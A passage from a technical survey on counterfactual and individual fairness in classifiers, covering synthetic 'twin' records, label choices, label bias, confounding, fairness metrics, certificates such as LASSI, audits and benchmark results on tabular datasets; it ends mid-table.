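With the logistic loss, making a classifier fair raises its average loss by at least the mutual information $I(A; Y \mid U)$, which measures how much the protected attribute $A$ reveals about the label $Y$ once we know $U$. Suppose that, among equal numbers of equally qualified men and women, loan officers approved 80 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. The best fair score is 0.6 for everyone, which raises the average loss from 0.587 to 0.673. Accuracy also falls. An unrestricted model approves the men and refuses the women,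 matching 70 percent of the officers' decisions, while a fair model has to make the same decision for both groups and matches at most 60 percent.

Those ten points are lost because the classifier disagrees with loan officers who treated equally qualified people differently, and a bank might not mind losing them. If the protected attribute had no effect on the label once we accounted for $U$, the minimum loss would be zero. We cannot use the theorem to determine whether an effect on the labels reflects prejudice or a real difference in outcomes. The theorem also takes the causal model as given, including the choice of which information belongs to $U$.

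The proof suggests a simple method, which is to train the best possible model without regard to fairness, then average its predictions for each person and their twin, weighted by the sizes of the two groups. If the twins are accurate, the averages are exactly counterfactually fair. If the twins may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, and the model's predictions change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the features, the average gap is at most $L\varepsilon$. In the worked example, with twins that undo only half the effect of $s$, $\varepsilon$ and $L$ are both 1, and the gap is 1.

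If the twins are used only for averaging predictions, the model may predict poorly for inaccurate twins, because they may not resemble the real records it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend also adding the twins to the training data, with labels copied from the real records, before averaging the predictions.

### Using the attribute to make decisions

Averaging the predictions for a person and their twin, the symmetric representation of Zuo and colleagues, and the prediction $x - s$ all require the person's protected attribute for every decision. Using the attribute this way may be unlawful in some settings. With the prediction $x - s$, a student who scores 1 on the test gets a prediction of 0 if $s = 1$ and 2 if $s = -1$. The model fully meets the counterfactual definition of fairness, but it fails the legal test in Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, which is based on what would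 have happened if only the person's race had been different. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or marital status, among other attributes. A bank could argue that it uses the attribute only to remove the attribute's effects, but it would still be giving different scores to people whose other features are the same.

Dropping the protected column does not fully avoid the problem. If the relationship column is still an input, the model can make the same correction less obviously, by using "husband" in place of marital status to subtract the effect of marriage.

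Data protection law imposes a separate limit, even if the attribute plays no part in the final decision. The European Union's AI Act originally contained an exception that allowed only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them, to use sensitive data to correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that exception with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to companies that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that buys a credit scoring tool, for example, may now be able to process such data to correct the tool's bias. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the permission already applies, although the deadlines for the main high-risk obligations have moved to 2027 and 2028.

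The article covers only "special categories" of personal data. According to the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and marital status are not on the list, so a company building twins with a different sex would not need this exception, although ordinary data protection rules would still apply. For race, the processing has to be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, and all of the article's conditions have to hold. Four of them matter most for twins:

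- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. Twins are synthetic, but the generators described so far learn from real records that include the protected attribute, so a company would have to explain why it needed those records.
- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data. This makes it difficult to hire an outside firm to build the twins.
- The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
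- The company must record why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions are easier to meet with a single round of training than with a system that needs each new applicant's race. A company can build the twins, train the classifier and then delete the sensitive data. Asking every future applicant for their race might not count as strictly necessary to correct bias. Article 4a also does not settle whether a decision may depend on race, which is a matter for anti-discrimination law.

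A company could compromise by using the protected attribute to build adjusted twins and then hiding the attribute from the classifier. In the worked example, this cuts the twin gap from 2 to 1, with a squared error of 0.5. To remove the rest of the gap without making the predictions useless, the classifier would need either the attribute itself or other features that reveal the student's background factors.

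## Which label a twin should carry

So far, every twin in the calculations has had the same label as its original. A twin stands for someone who never applied for the loan or took the exam, so the data contain no outcome for them, and whoever builds the twin has to supply the label.

### Copying, generating or predicting the label

Sharma and colleagues and Li and colleagues both copy the original record's label to its twin. This assumes that the label is correct for the original and would still be correct if the protected attribute were different. The assumption is often reasonable for loans, because if a man with certain finances deserved a loan, so does a woman with the same finances. It can be false in medicine. If a disease is more common in men for biological reasons, a man's diagnosis may be wrong for his female twin.

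Another option is to generate the label together with the features. Ma and colleagues train CLAIRE's decoder to rebuild both, so a change in the protected attribute can change the label too. The new label estimates what would have happened under the conditions that produced the records, including any prejudice. That is useful for measuring past discrimination, but a classifier trained on these labels will learn to repeat it. CLAIRE avoids the problem because it uses its twins only in the gap penalty, which does not depend on their labels.

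Yao and Liu generate the twin's features, then use the model they trained on the original records to predict the twin's label. They assume that the protected attribute affects the outcome only through the features. The label is also only as reliable as that model, whose unfairness they want to explain.

Adding twins with predicted labels to the training data may not change the model. Suppose the model that predicted the labels already has the lowest loss it can reach on the original records. It also fits the twins' labels perfectly, because it produced them, so no other model can do better on the combined data, and retraining gives the same model. This holds for squared error, and for logistic loss if the label is the predicted probability rather than a rounded yes or no. Yao and Liu instead replace selected records with their twins, which changes the balance between the groups.

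### The worked example with other labels

In the example of the students, the test score and the later grade both equal $u + s$, and the adjusted twin's test score is $u - s$. Let the twin's grade be $u + ks$, where $k = 1$ means copying the original's grade and $k = -1$ means recomputing it from the equation. If the model sees both $x$ and $s$, the best linear prediction is

$$x - \frac{1+k}{2}\, s$$

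and the twin gap is $|1 - k|$. For the student with $u = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and a grade of 1.5, this gives:

| Twin's label | Twin's grade | Fitted prediction | Twin gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 1.5 | $x - s$ | 0 |
| Halfway between copied and recomputed | 0.5 | $x - s/2$ | 1 |
| Recomputed | −0.5 | $x$ | 2 |
| Predicted by the model trained on records alone | −0.5 | $x$ | 2 |

With recomputed labels, the gap is as large as it was without twins, because the classifier learns the old disparity from the twins. The twin's features are correct in every row, and only the label differs.

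Copying removes the gap because the model predicts the average of the two groups' grades, which is 0.5 for students with $u = 0.5$, not because 1.5 is the right grade for both.

That average may not be fair. In the earlier example, loan officers approved 80 percent of men and 40 percent of equally qualified women. With equal numbers of men and women, copied labels give everyone a score of 0.6. If the officers judged the men correctly and were prejudiced against the women, both should score 0.8. The average also depends on the mix of applicants. If nine in ten were women, everyone would score 0.44, so copying would mostly extend the women's treatment to the men.

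### When the label records discrimination

Suppose a loan officer wrongly refused a qualified woman. Her male twin has the same finances, and if he is given a copy of her label, the training data contains two wrongful refusals. A classifier that refuses both people fits these records perfectly and has no twin gap. If three of her twins pass the filter, the data contains four wrongful refusals. The female twins of approved men push the classifier toward approving women, but they do not correct her label.

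Labels can be wrong even when no one has made a prejudiced decision about the person. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of medical records that miss illnesses in people with poor access to care. Copying an undiagnosed patient's label to the twin adds a second record with the same error.

Even a few wrong labels can change a model's prediction. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) searched for small sets of training labels that, if flipped before retraining the network, would change its prediction for a given person. On three small datasets, they tried every eligible label, and a single flip was enough for 65 of 313 people. On four larger ones, including Adult and COMPAS, they allowed flips of up to 0.1 percent of the labels and succeeded for 9 to 22 percent of the people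 they tested. These flips were found by deliberate search, so real errors would usually have less effect. Flipping randomly chosen labels from the same pool changed the prediction for 2.5 to 7.5 percent of people.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) separates label bias from historical bias. Under label bias, the features are sound but the recorded outcome is wrong, as with the refused woman. Under historical bias, both the features and the label would be different in a fairer world. For example, the bank may have applied a sensible income rule to everyone, but the woman's income was low because her employer underpaid her. It is then sometimes reasonable to assume that the same rule would link features to labels in the fairer world. A predicted label is most defensible under this assumption. Her adjusted twin has a higher income, so he qualifies for the loan under the rule. But a classifier trained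 on him learns the same income rule and still refuses her. To approve her, it would have to learn that someone with her actual income should get the loan, so her own label would have to change.

### Removing or relabelling suspect records

If the labels are the problem, we can try to find the bad ones before training. The pairs that Li and colleagues exclude, because their labels differ, are the natural place to look. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *AIM*, score each record $i$ by comparing it with records $j$ from the other group:

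$$\hat{b}_i = \frac{\sum_j c_j\, \sigma(x_i, x_j)\, \mathbb{1}[y_j \neq y_i]}{\sum_j c_j\, \sigma(x_i, x_j)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the similarity of two people's features, and $c_j$ is the credibility of $j$'s label, the similarity-weighted share of people in $j$'s own group who had the same outcome. Suppose the bank refused a woman a loan, and the data contain three men equally similar to her. Two got loans, and their labels have credibilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The third was refused, and his label has a credibility of 0.3. Her score is $1.7/2.0 = 0.85$, which suggests that her refusal was unfair. The credibility weights keep one man who got a loan when most men like him were refused from making every similar woman look like a victim of discrimination.

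Liu and colleagues either remove high-scoring records or add new ones based on low-scoring records. Each new record blends two similar people from the same group, so it is not a twin, but its label is copied. On Adult, with a neural network and sex as the protected attribute, the share of predictions that stayed the same when they flipped sex rose from 93.9 percent to 98.2 percent with removal and 98.7 percent with the new records. Accuracy fell from 84.4 percent to 83.7 percent with removal and stayed at 84.4 percent with the new records. The equalized odds gap fell from 11.6 points to 7.3 and 7.6 points respectively. This result is more interesting, because deleting the sex column would have kept 100 percent of predictions the same when sex was flipped, although the original gap varied a lot between runs.

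Looking for wrong labels in the Adult dataset is odd because its label records a person's income, not a decision such as a loan officer's. A low-earning woman with a high score may have been underpaid, but the census still recorded her income correctly. Removing her record makes the data describe a fairer labour market than the real one.

Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, find suspect records through their effect on a trained model:

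1. Generate random pairs of people who differ in the protected attribute and are otherwise the same or nearly so.
2. Find the pairs whose members receive different decisions, and assume that the model treated the one with the less confident prediction unfairly.
3. Rank the training records by their responsibility for these decisions, using influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a record were missing from training.
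4. Remove the top 1 percent, retrain, and continue until the share of pairs with different decisions stops falling.

They illustrate this with seven invented loan decisions. The bank refused a Black applicant with an income of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 but approved white applicants with incomes of 0.8 and 1.0. A model trained on all seven records treated the two applicants differently in 26 percent of 700 pairs identical except for race. Without the refused applicant's record, this happened in only one pair. Also removing the next record in the ranking raised the share to 16 percent. That record belonged to a Black applicant with an income of 1.0 who got a loan, so a high rank does not show that a label is wrong.

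Flip twins would have kept the wrongful refusal and added another, for a white applicant with the same income.

In the main experiments, Verma and colleagues trained small neural networks with 240 different settings on six real datasets, two of which had two versions of the task. The comparisons included massaging, which relabels records. *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* (2017) uses it to represent methods that modify only the label. The table shows averages over the eight tasks, based on the network with the fewest unequal decisions for each method and task. Paired people had the same categorical features, and their numerical features differed by at most 10 percent of the range.

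| Training data | Pairs with different decisions | Accuracy on cleaned test data | Difference between groups' approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 5.6% | 79% | 18 points |
| Protected column deleted | 1.2% | 80% | 11 points |
| Massaged labels | 5.0% | 80% | 11 points |
| Suspect records removed | 0.65% | 91% | 12 points |

Removal roughly halved the share of unequal decisions compared with deleting the column. When the pairs had to match exactly, both methods brought the share to zero, as deletion always does in that case. One dataset of 52 salaries distorts the average for massaging and makes it look almost useless here. Without that dataset, massaging reduces the share from 6.2 to 3.0 percent.

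The gain in accuracy is much less convincing. Verma and colleagues reasonably argue that a model should not be penalized for disagreeing with biased decisions, so they removed suspect records from the test data as well, but they used their own method to identify those records. On one task, predicting actual reoffending, their network was right 100 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a network trained on all the records. Nobody can predict reoffending perfectly from ten features, so the cleaning probably removed the hard cases along with any unfair ones.

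Relabelling keeps the person in the data, which matters most when a group is small. Yao and Liu found that changing the most influential labels improved group fairness on real data but not on synthetic data with clean labels. When they added errors to the synthetic labels, relabelling became more effective. This is fairly good evidence that relabelling helps by repairing labels, though they did not measure individual fairness. More recent methods include *Fair-OBNC* (2024), which corrects suspect labels while also bringing the groups' rates of positive labels closer together. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, instead use a separate pretrained model to select reliable training examples.

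Either step could come before augmentation, so that the twins copy better labels. Neither would help much against prejudice so consistent that the other group has almost no comparable people to reveal it.

### When a third factor drives both attribute and label

Sometimes the protected attribute and the label are related only because something else influences both, which is called confounding. Age, for example, affects both marriage and income, so married people would earn more on average even if marriage had no effect on earnings. In that case the copied label is correct, because the married manager's unmarried twin is still 44 and still a high earner. A generated label could easily be wrong, since never-married people in the data are younger and earn less.

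Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, study when augmentation removes such a link. In their setup, the feature $Z_0$ determines the label, and hidden factors influence both $Z_0$ and another feature $Z_i$, but neither feature influences the other. They show that their measure of confounding is twice the mutual information, $2\,I(Z_0; Z_i)$, and that it falls to zero in generated data where $Z_0$, $Z_i$ or both no longer depend on the hidden factors. A twin does this by changing $Z_i$, the protected attribute. Reddy and colleagues prefer to change $Z_0$ and the label together while keeping $Z_i$ fixed. Altering the finished record without separating the two features, for example by pasting patches of one image into another, does not break the link.

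The proof applies to the new data, and mixing that data with the original records can restore some of the link between the protected attribute and the label. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group have positive labels. If we add a flip twin of every record and copy its label, both rates become 50 percent. If we instead copy every record with its label and assign the copy a random protected attribute, the rates become 65 and 35 percent, so half the original difference remains.

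Reddy and colleagues tested augmentation on image datasets in which the training data was deliberately confounded and the test data was not. In the digit datasets, each digit usually had its own colour or texture. In the face dataset, the task was to recognise blond hair, which was much more common among the women than the men. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Coloured digits | Digits on coloured backgrounds | Textured digits | Faces |
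|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 | 91.2 |
| Plus repeated unconfounded images | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| Plus CycleGAN images (changes $Z_i$) | 68.8 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 90.5 |
| Plus conditional GAN images (changes $Z_0$) | 61.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 90.8 |
| Plus conditional VAE images (changes $Z_0$) | 69.3 | 51.6 | 31.9 | 91.3 |
| Plus diffusion images (changes $Z_0$) | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 94.7 |

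The last three generators make the same change in theory, yet diffusion helped on every dataset and the GAN hurt on every one. The quality of the generator mattered more than the choice of feature to change. Repeating the unconfounded images already in the training data also beat every generator except diffusion.

Reddy and colleagues also needed those unconfounded images for the conditional generators, which they trained on nothing else. In a table of people, the equivalent would be records that lack the usual link, such as those of unmarried people in their fifties and married people in their early twenties. There may be few such records, and if the third factor is not in the table, there is no direct way to identify them.

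## Measuring whether predictions are individually fair

A bank has to check whether similar applicants get similar scores, whichever twins and labels it used in training. The usual measures can give conflicting results, and a useless classifier does perfectly on several of them.

The table shows ten invented applicants in five pairs. Each pair is a woman and a man with comparable records and positive labels. The bank approves anyone who scores above 0.6. The "flipped" columns give the score after changing only the entry for sex.

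| Pair | Woman | Woman, flipped | Man | Man, flipped | Gap within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

### Gaps between real people

Li and colleagues find real comparable pairs in the test data and report the mean gap and the upper quartile, which is the gap that a quarter of the pairs exceed. They do this separately for pairs with positive and negative labels. Here the mean is 0.10 and the upper quartile is 0.12. A reader couldn't tell from either number that pair D has a gap of 0.22 and that only the man in it gets a loan.

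The mean also doesn't show who is ahead in each pair. The man is ahead in all five, but the mean would be the same if the woman were ahead in some of them. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) adapt score-based measures to show how the harm is distributed between subgroups, while keeping the evidence about each individual.

Another problem is that averaging over pairs weights each person by their number of comparable partners and leaves out anyone who has none. Most high earners in the Adult dataset have no comparable partner, so a test based on pairs would provide little information about high earners.

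Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, give each person a separate measure, which compares their prediction with a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions:

$$\mathrm{IF}_i = \Big|\, f(x_i) - \sum_j P_{ij}\, f(x_j) \Big|$$

The weights $P_{ij}$ add up to 1 and are larger for closer neighbours. A person with no neighbours is compared only with themselves and gets a perfect zero, so Zhao and Ng also report how many people have neighbours and give separate results for those people. Differences can also cancel out. Someone who scores 0.6 and has two equally close neighbours who score 0.4 and 0.8 gets a zero, although both gaps are 0.2. The neighbours may also share the person's protected attribute, so the measure does not isolate that attribute's effect.

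All these results depend on who else is in the data and how we measure similarity. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) therefore compares methods under one fixed distance.

### Decisions that change with the attribute

Flipping sex changes two of the ten decisions in the table, both in pair A, so the share of changed decisions is 20 percent. *EARN Fairness* (2024) instead uses the share that stays the same. Deleting the sex column brings the share of changed decisions to zero, even if the classifier still uses proxies for sex.

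Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The Matrix Reloaded*, sort the decisions into a counterfactual confusion matrix, which compares each person's decision with their twin's:

| | Twin approved | Twin refused |
|---|---|---|
| Person approved | 5 (2 women, 3 men) | 1 (a man) |
| Person refused | 1 (a woman) | 3 (2 women, 1 man) |

The positive switch rate is the share of refused people whose twins are approved. It is 1 in 3 for women and 0 in 1 for men. The negative switch rate is the share of approved people whose twins are refused, which is 0 in 2 for women and 1 in 4 for men. Both changes favour being a man, but the overall switch rate does not show this because it is 20 percent for both sexes.

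Pinto and colleagues also calculate a correlation between the two sets of decisions. If $CP$ and $CN$ are the numbers of consistent approvals and refusals, and $SP$ and $SN$ are the numbers of switches to approval and refusal, it is

$$\frac{CP \cdot CN - SP \cdot SN}{\sqrt{(CP+SP)(CP+SN)(CN+SP)(CN+SN)}} = \frac{5 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{6 \cdot 6 \cdot 4 \cdot 4}} \approx 0.58$$

A classifier that approves everyone has a perfect switch rate of zero, but its correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero), so we can at least tell that something is wrong.

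Counting changed decisions ignores how far the scores move. With a cutoff of 50 percent, a score could drop from 90 to 55 percent without changing the decision, while a drop from 50.5 to 49.5 percent would change it. Pinto and colleagues therefore also measure the root mean square difference between each person's score and their twin's, which is 0.06 in our example.

The researchers intend the matrix for twins whose related features also change. Their generator gives each of a twin's numerical features the same rank in the other group as the original had in its own, among people with the same label. The matrix can therefore show switched predictions even if the classifier never sees the attribute. In a model that predicts complications after heart surgery, 10.4 percent of predictions switched when the researchers changed patients from smokers to non-smokers or the reverse, although smoking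 was not an input.

But the switch rate depends heavily on the generator. In the surgery data, 88 percent of smokers were men, so a smoker's non-smoking twin also tended to become more like a woman. After the researchers reduced this link between smoking and sex, the same model's switch rate rose to 14.6 percent. On a heart disease dataset, one model had a switch rate of 35.6 percent with the researchers' twins and 21.3 percent with twins from a GAN. Some of these switches may be medically justified, since sex can affect the risk of disease.

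### Distances between score distributions

Some papers, including the one on CLAIRE, compare the scores a group of people would get under one value of the protected attribute with the scores they would get under another. One measure is the Earthmover distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) expresses it through quantiles, and its simplest version is

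$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \big| F_a^{-1}(r) - F_{a'}^{-1}(r) \big|\, dr$$

where $F_a^{-1}(r)$ is the score at rank $r$ when everyone has attribute $a$. In practice, we sort both lists of scores and average the differences between entries in the same position. With all ten applicants as women, the lowest scores are 0.33, 0.35 and 0.48. With all ten as men, they are 0.37, 0.41 and 0.55. The average difference over all ten positions is 0.06.

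This distance equals the average gap between a record and its flip twin only because everyone scores higher as a man. Suppose one person scores 0.8 as a woman and 0.4 as a man, and another scores 0.4 as a woman and 0.8 as a man. The list of scores as women and the list of scores as men both contain 0.4 and 0.8, so the distance between them is zero, although each person's score differs from their twin's by 0.4. The maximum mean discrepancy has the same weakness because it also does not depend on who received which score.

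### Small gaps without better treatment

The bank can shrink every gap without changing a single decision, by moving each score nine tenths of the way towards the cutoff:

$$s' = 0.6 + \frac{s - 0.6}{10}$$

| Measure | Original scores | Compressed scores | Everyone scores 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between real pairs | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Upper quartile | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Distance between distributions | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0 |
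| Decisions that switch | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Correlation with twins' decisions | 0.58 | 0.58 | Undefined |

The compressed scores rank the applicants in the same order, so the AUC does not change either. Li and colleagues measure predictive performance by AUC and average precision, which both depend only on the ranking. A method that merely compressed the scores would therefore appear to improve fairness without reducing predictive performance. A rough check is to compare the reductions in the mean and the upper quartile. Uniform compression shrinks both by the same percentage, so unequal reductions suggest that the method did more than compress the scores uniformly.

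*Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) makes the same point about models that predict the time until an event. Multiplying a linear model's weights by a constant below 1 makes it look fairer without changing the ranking, but it affects accuracy measures that use the predicted probabilities, so reporting one of these would help expose compression. Another remedy is to compare percentiles instead of scores, as *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) does. Percentiles make sense if the bank uses only the ranking. If it sets interest rates from the scores, compression brings people's treatment closer together, and the measure should reflect this.

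A classifier with no unfair gaps can still treat people badly. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) gives the example of a college admissions system that rejects everyone. Similar applicants receive similar treatment, but those who would have done well can rightly complain. In another example, the designers of a tool for predicting reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason, which leaves every gap unchanged.

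Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that someone can also reorder part of the ranking without increasing the gap between any two people's scores. Suppose the bank reverses the scores between 0.6 and 0.7, so that 0.66 becomes 0.54 and 0.70 becomes 0.50, and lowers all higher scores by 0.2. No two people end up further apart, and the mean gap in the table falls from 0.10 to about 0.05. But the man in pair A, who drops from 0.66 to 0.54, now ranks below the woman at 0.57. If most people between 0.6 and 0.7 belong to one group, the change harms mainly that group. Räz notes that group fairness measures would detect some of these manipulations.

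### Testing with the twins used in training

A test is circular if it uses the same definition of similarity as the training. In the earlier student example, the model would have scored perfectly on new twins from the faulty generator, even though its true gap was large.

In their heart disease experiment, Pinto and colleagues tested each classifier on twins from the same generator that made its training twins. The switch rate on their own twins fell from 35.6 to 12.2 percent after they added such twins to the training data. With the GAN's twins, it fell from 21.3 to 4.8 percent. Testing each classifier on the other generator's twins would be better evidence of whether it had become fairer.

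Li and colleagues avoid part of the problem by testing on real people, so the test data contain no generator errors. But they use the same thresholds for the generated twins and the test pairs. If the thresholds leave out a difference that matters, such as what an arrest record means for people of different races, the test leaves it out too. The comparison may also put some rival methods at a disadvantage, because they were designed around other definitions of similarity. Repeating the test with a definition that none of the methods used in training would address both concerns.

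Another option is to use a simulator, whose known equations determine each person's true twin. In *fAux*, Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) used one to evaluate fairness tests. They merged pairs of unrelated real datasets, one supplying the label and the other the protected attribute, and controlled how strongly the two were linked. They could then calculate which predictions were unfair and check whether each test found them.

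Their own test, fAux, doesn't need twins. A second network predicts the protected attribute from the features, and the test checks whether small changes that affect this prediction also affect the classifier's score. They compared it with FlipTest, which uses a GAN to map one group onto the other. They scored both tests by average precision, which is 1 if a test ranks every unfair prediction above every fair one. Across eight datasets, FlipTest scored between 0.43 and 0.88, with large differences between runs on some datasets. The version of fAux that rescales the gradients scored between 0.82 and 1.00, but the basic version scored as low as 0.31. When the simulated bias was weak, fAux could do no better than guessing. A simulator shows exactly which predictions are unfair, but real data may not resemble the data it generates.

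### Certificates

A test on twins covers only the twins someone generated, while a certificate is a proof that no member of a whole set of similar people would receive a different decision.

For a linear model on tabular data, the proof can be simple arithmetic. The thresholds for Adult allow each continuous feature to change by 0.025 and one discrete feature to change. Suppose the absolute weights on the continuous features add up to 4, so together they can move the score (before the model converts it to a probability) by at most 0.1. If changing the discrete feature can move the score by at most 0.3 and changing the protected attribute by at most 0.2, a comparable person's score can differ from the applicant's by at most 0.6. An applicant who scores 0.7 above the cutoff therefore gets the same decision as every comparable person. The bound may be stricter than necessary because the set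 of comparable people includes impossible ones, such as unmarried husbands.

For images, it makes little sense to define similar people by limits on each pixel. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, use a generative model instead. Their method, LASSI, encodes a photograph as a latent code $z$ and finds a direction $a$ that changes an attribute such as pale skin, for example by subtracting the average code of images without the attribute from the average code of images with it. The set of similar people is a line segment:

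$$S(x) = \{\, z + t\,a \;:\; |t| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

It contains infinitely many versions of the person, from darker to paler. LASSI trains a network to give all of them nearly the same representation, then certifies the result in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the position on the segment many times, and use the results to calculate a distance $d_{cs}$ that the smoothed representation cannot exceed anywhere on the segment.
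2. Add random noise to the representation, and calculate a radius $d_{rs}$ within which the smoothed classifier's decision cannot change.
3. Issue a certificate if $d_{cs} < d_{rs}$.

Both calculations rely on random samples, so each has a small chance of error. If each chance is at most 1 percent, the certificate is valid with at least 98 percent probability.

The theorem requires a bijective generative model, in which every image has exactly one code and decoding that code returns the same image. Variational autoencoders don't qualify because they rebuild records only approximately. LASSI instead uses Glow, which is designed to be reversible. But bijectivity doesn't guarantee that the segment contains the right people. Moving along the direction for pale skin may also change other traits, and Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that the segment can miss people whom a human would consider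 similar. The results also depend heavily on the choice of direction. For ordinary classifiers that detect smiles, the share of certified faces was 0.6 percent with one way of calculating the direction for pale skin and 34.0 percent with another, though the range also differed.

Certificates can be circular too, since LASSI trains and certifies on the same segments. To check them against known answers, Peychev and colleagues used computer-drawn shapes, with images of each object at 15 orientations. LASSI certified 81.3 percent of the test images. Decisions changed across the real orientations for only 0.3 percent, none of which LASSI had certified. The remaining 18.4 percent received the same decision at every orientation but no certificate, so a missing certificate does not mean the decision is unfair.

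### Audits of deployed models

Tests before release cannot include every kind of person the classifier will encounter later. *Prediction Sensitivity* proposes a check on every new prediction, using two gradients:

$$PS(x) = |\nabla \mathcal{A}(x)| \cdot |\nabla \mathcal{F}(x)|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the classifier, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a network that predicts the protected attribute. The value is high if the features that reveal the attribute also strongly influence the decision, in which case the system can pass the decision to a person. The system does not need the applicant's protected attribute.

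The check can give false positives, because $\mathcal{A}$ learns correlations as well as causal effects. It can also miss a classifier's use of proxies. If the protected column is among the inputs, $\mathcal{A}$ can predict the attribute perfectly from that column alone, and a classifier that relies only on proxies would then have a sensitivity close to zero.

In tests on real data, the researchers treated a prediction as suspect if a classifier trained on flip twins made a different one. The check distinguished suspect predictions from the rest with an AUC of about 0.66 to 0.70 on Adult and 0.75 to 0.78 on COMPAS (guessing would give 0.5 on either). The researchers acknowledge that the comparison classifier may itself discriminate through proxies, so some of the check's apparent errors may be correct.

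Only someone with access to the model's internals can calculate these gradients. A regulator or journalist usually has to run a black-box audit, which means sending queries and studying the answers. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) treats such an audit as a statistical test that continues until there is enough evidence to decide whether unfairness exceeds a set tolerance. It measures group fairness, as do most recent audit methods. Many of these methods also assume that the auditor knows the distribution of the people the model serves, which *P2NIA* (2025) describes as unrealistic when the company does not cooperate.

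An auditor could test individual fairness by sending a company's model each record together with its twin. But two queries that differ only in sex are easy to recognise, and a dishonest company could make sure they get the same answer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) studies how vulnerable black-box audits of group fairness are to such manipulation. Even if the company answers honestly, the result may no longer hold after it updates its model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) examines this problem for statistical parity.

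## Results on tabular data

Deleting the protected column takes no effort, so it is the baseline that twins have to beat. Li and colleagues give numerical results for four datasets and two kinds of classifier. In every case, average gaps were smaller when they both added comparable twins and deleted the column than when they only deleted it. Twins were less reliable when the column was kept, and on the Dutch census they did worse than deletion on both fairness and prediction.

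### The test data and the rival methods

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network on each dataset, and averaged the network's results over five runs. They then measured the score gaps between comparable real people in the test data. The last two columns below give the number of twins as a percentage of training records.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Test records | Positive test pairs | Negative test pairs | Twins for mixing | Twins for AntiDRO |
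|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Marital status | 15,060 | 193 | 10,412 | 45% | 226% |
| COMPAS | Race and sex | 1,541 | 2,571 | 1,020 | 149% | 185% |
| Law School | Race | 5,200 | 1,530 | 118 | 56% | 339% |
| OULAD | Age band | 5,385 | 3,927 | 608 | 523% | 748% |
| Dutch census | Sex | 6,556 | 6,727 | 9,390 | 205% | 771% |

For COMPAS, the fifth dataset, Li and colleagues published plots instead of numbers, with separate results for pairs who differ in both race and sex, in at least one, and in neither. The pairs who differ in neither serve as a control, because any gap between them must come from their other features. The results for the other datasets have no such control, so we cannot tell how much of each gap comes from the small differences in other features that the thresholds allow.

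Besides deletion, there were four rival methods. Projection fits a logistic regression that predicts the protected attribute, then removes the direction it relies on from every record. With a single direction $w$, a record $x$ becomes

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Afterwards $w \cdot x' = 0$ for everyone, so that regression can no longer distinguish the groups. SenSR uses the same kind of direction to search for the altered records that the classifier handles worst, and trains the classifier on them. SenSeI also searches for damaging alterations, but takes into account how far each one moves the record and the prediction. LCIFR uses logical rules to define which people are similar, and trains a representation that stays nearly the same for similar people. Li and colleagues tested SenSR, SenSeI and LCIFR only with the neural network, because they don't work with a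 standard logistic regression package.

The next two tables give the AUC out of 100, then the mean gaps in points for positive and negative pairs. The first table is for the neural network.

| Method | Adult: AUC | Adult: gaps | Law School: AUC | Law School: gaps | OULAD: AUC | OULAD: gaps | Dutch: AUC | Dutch: gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.2 | 33.2 / 13.0 | 85.7 | 5.4 / 12.6 | 65.8 | 6.6 / 6.8 | 90.2 | 15.9 / 21.4 |
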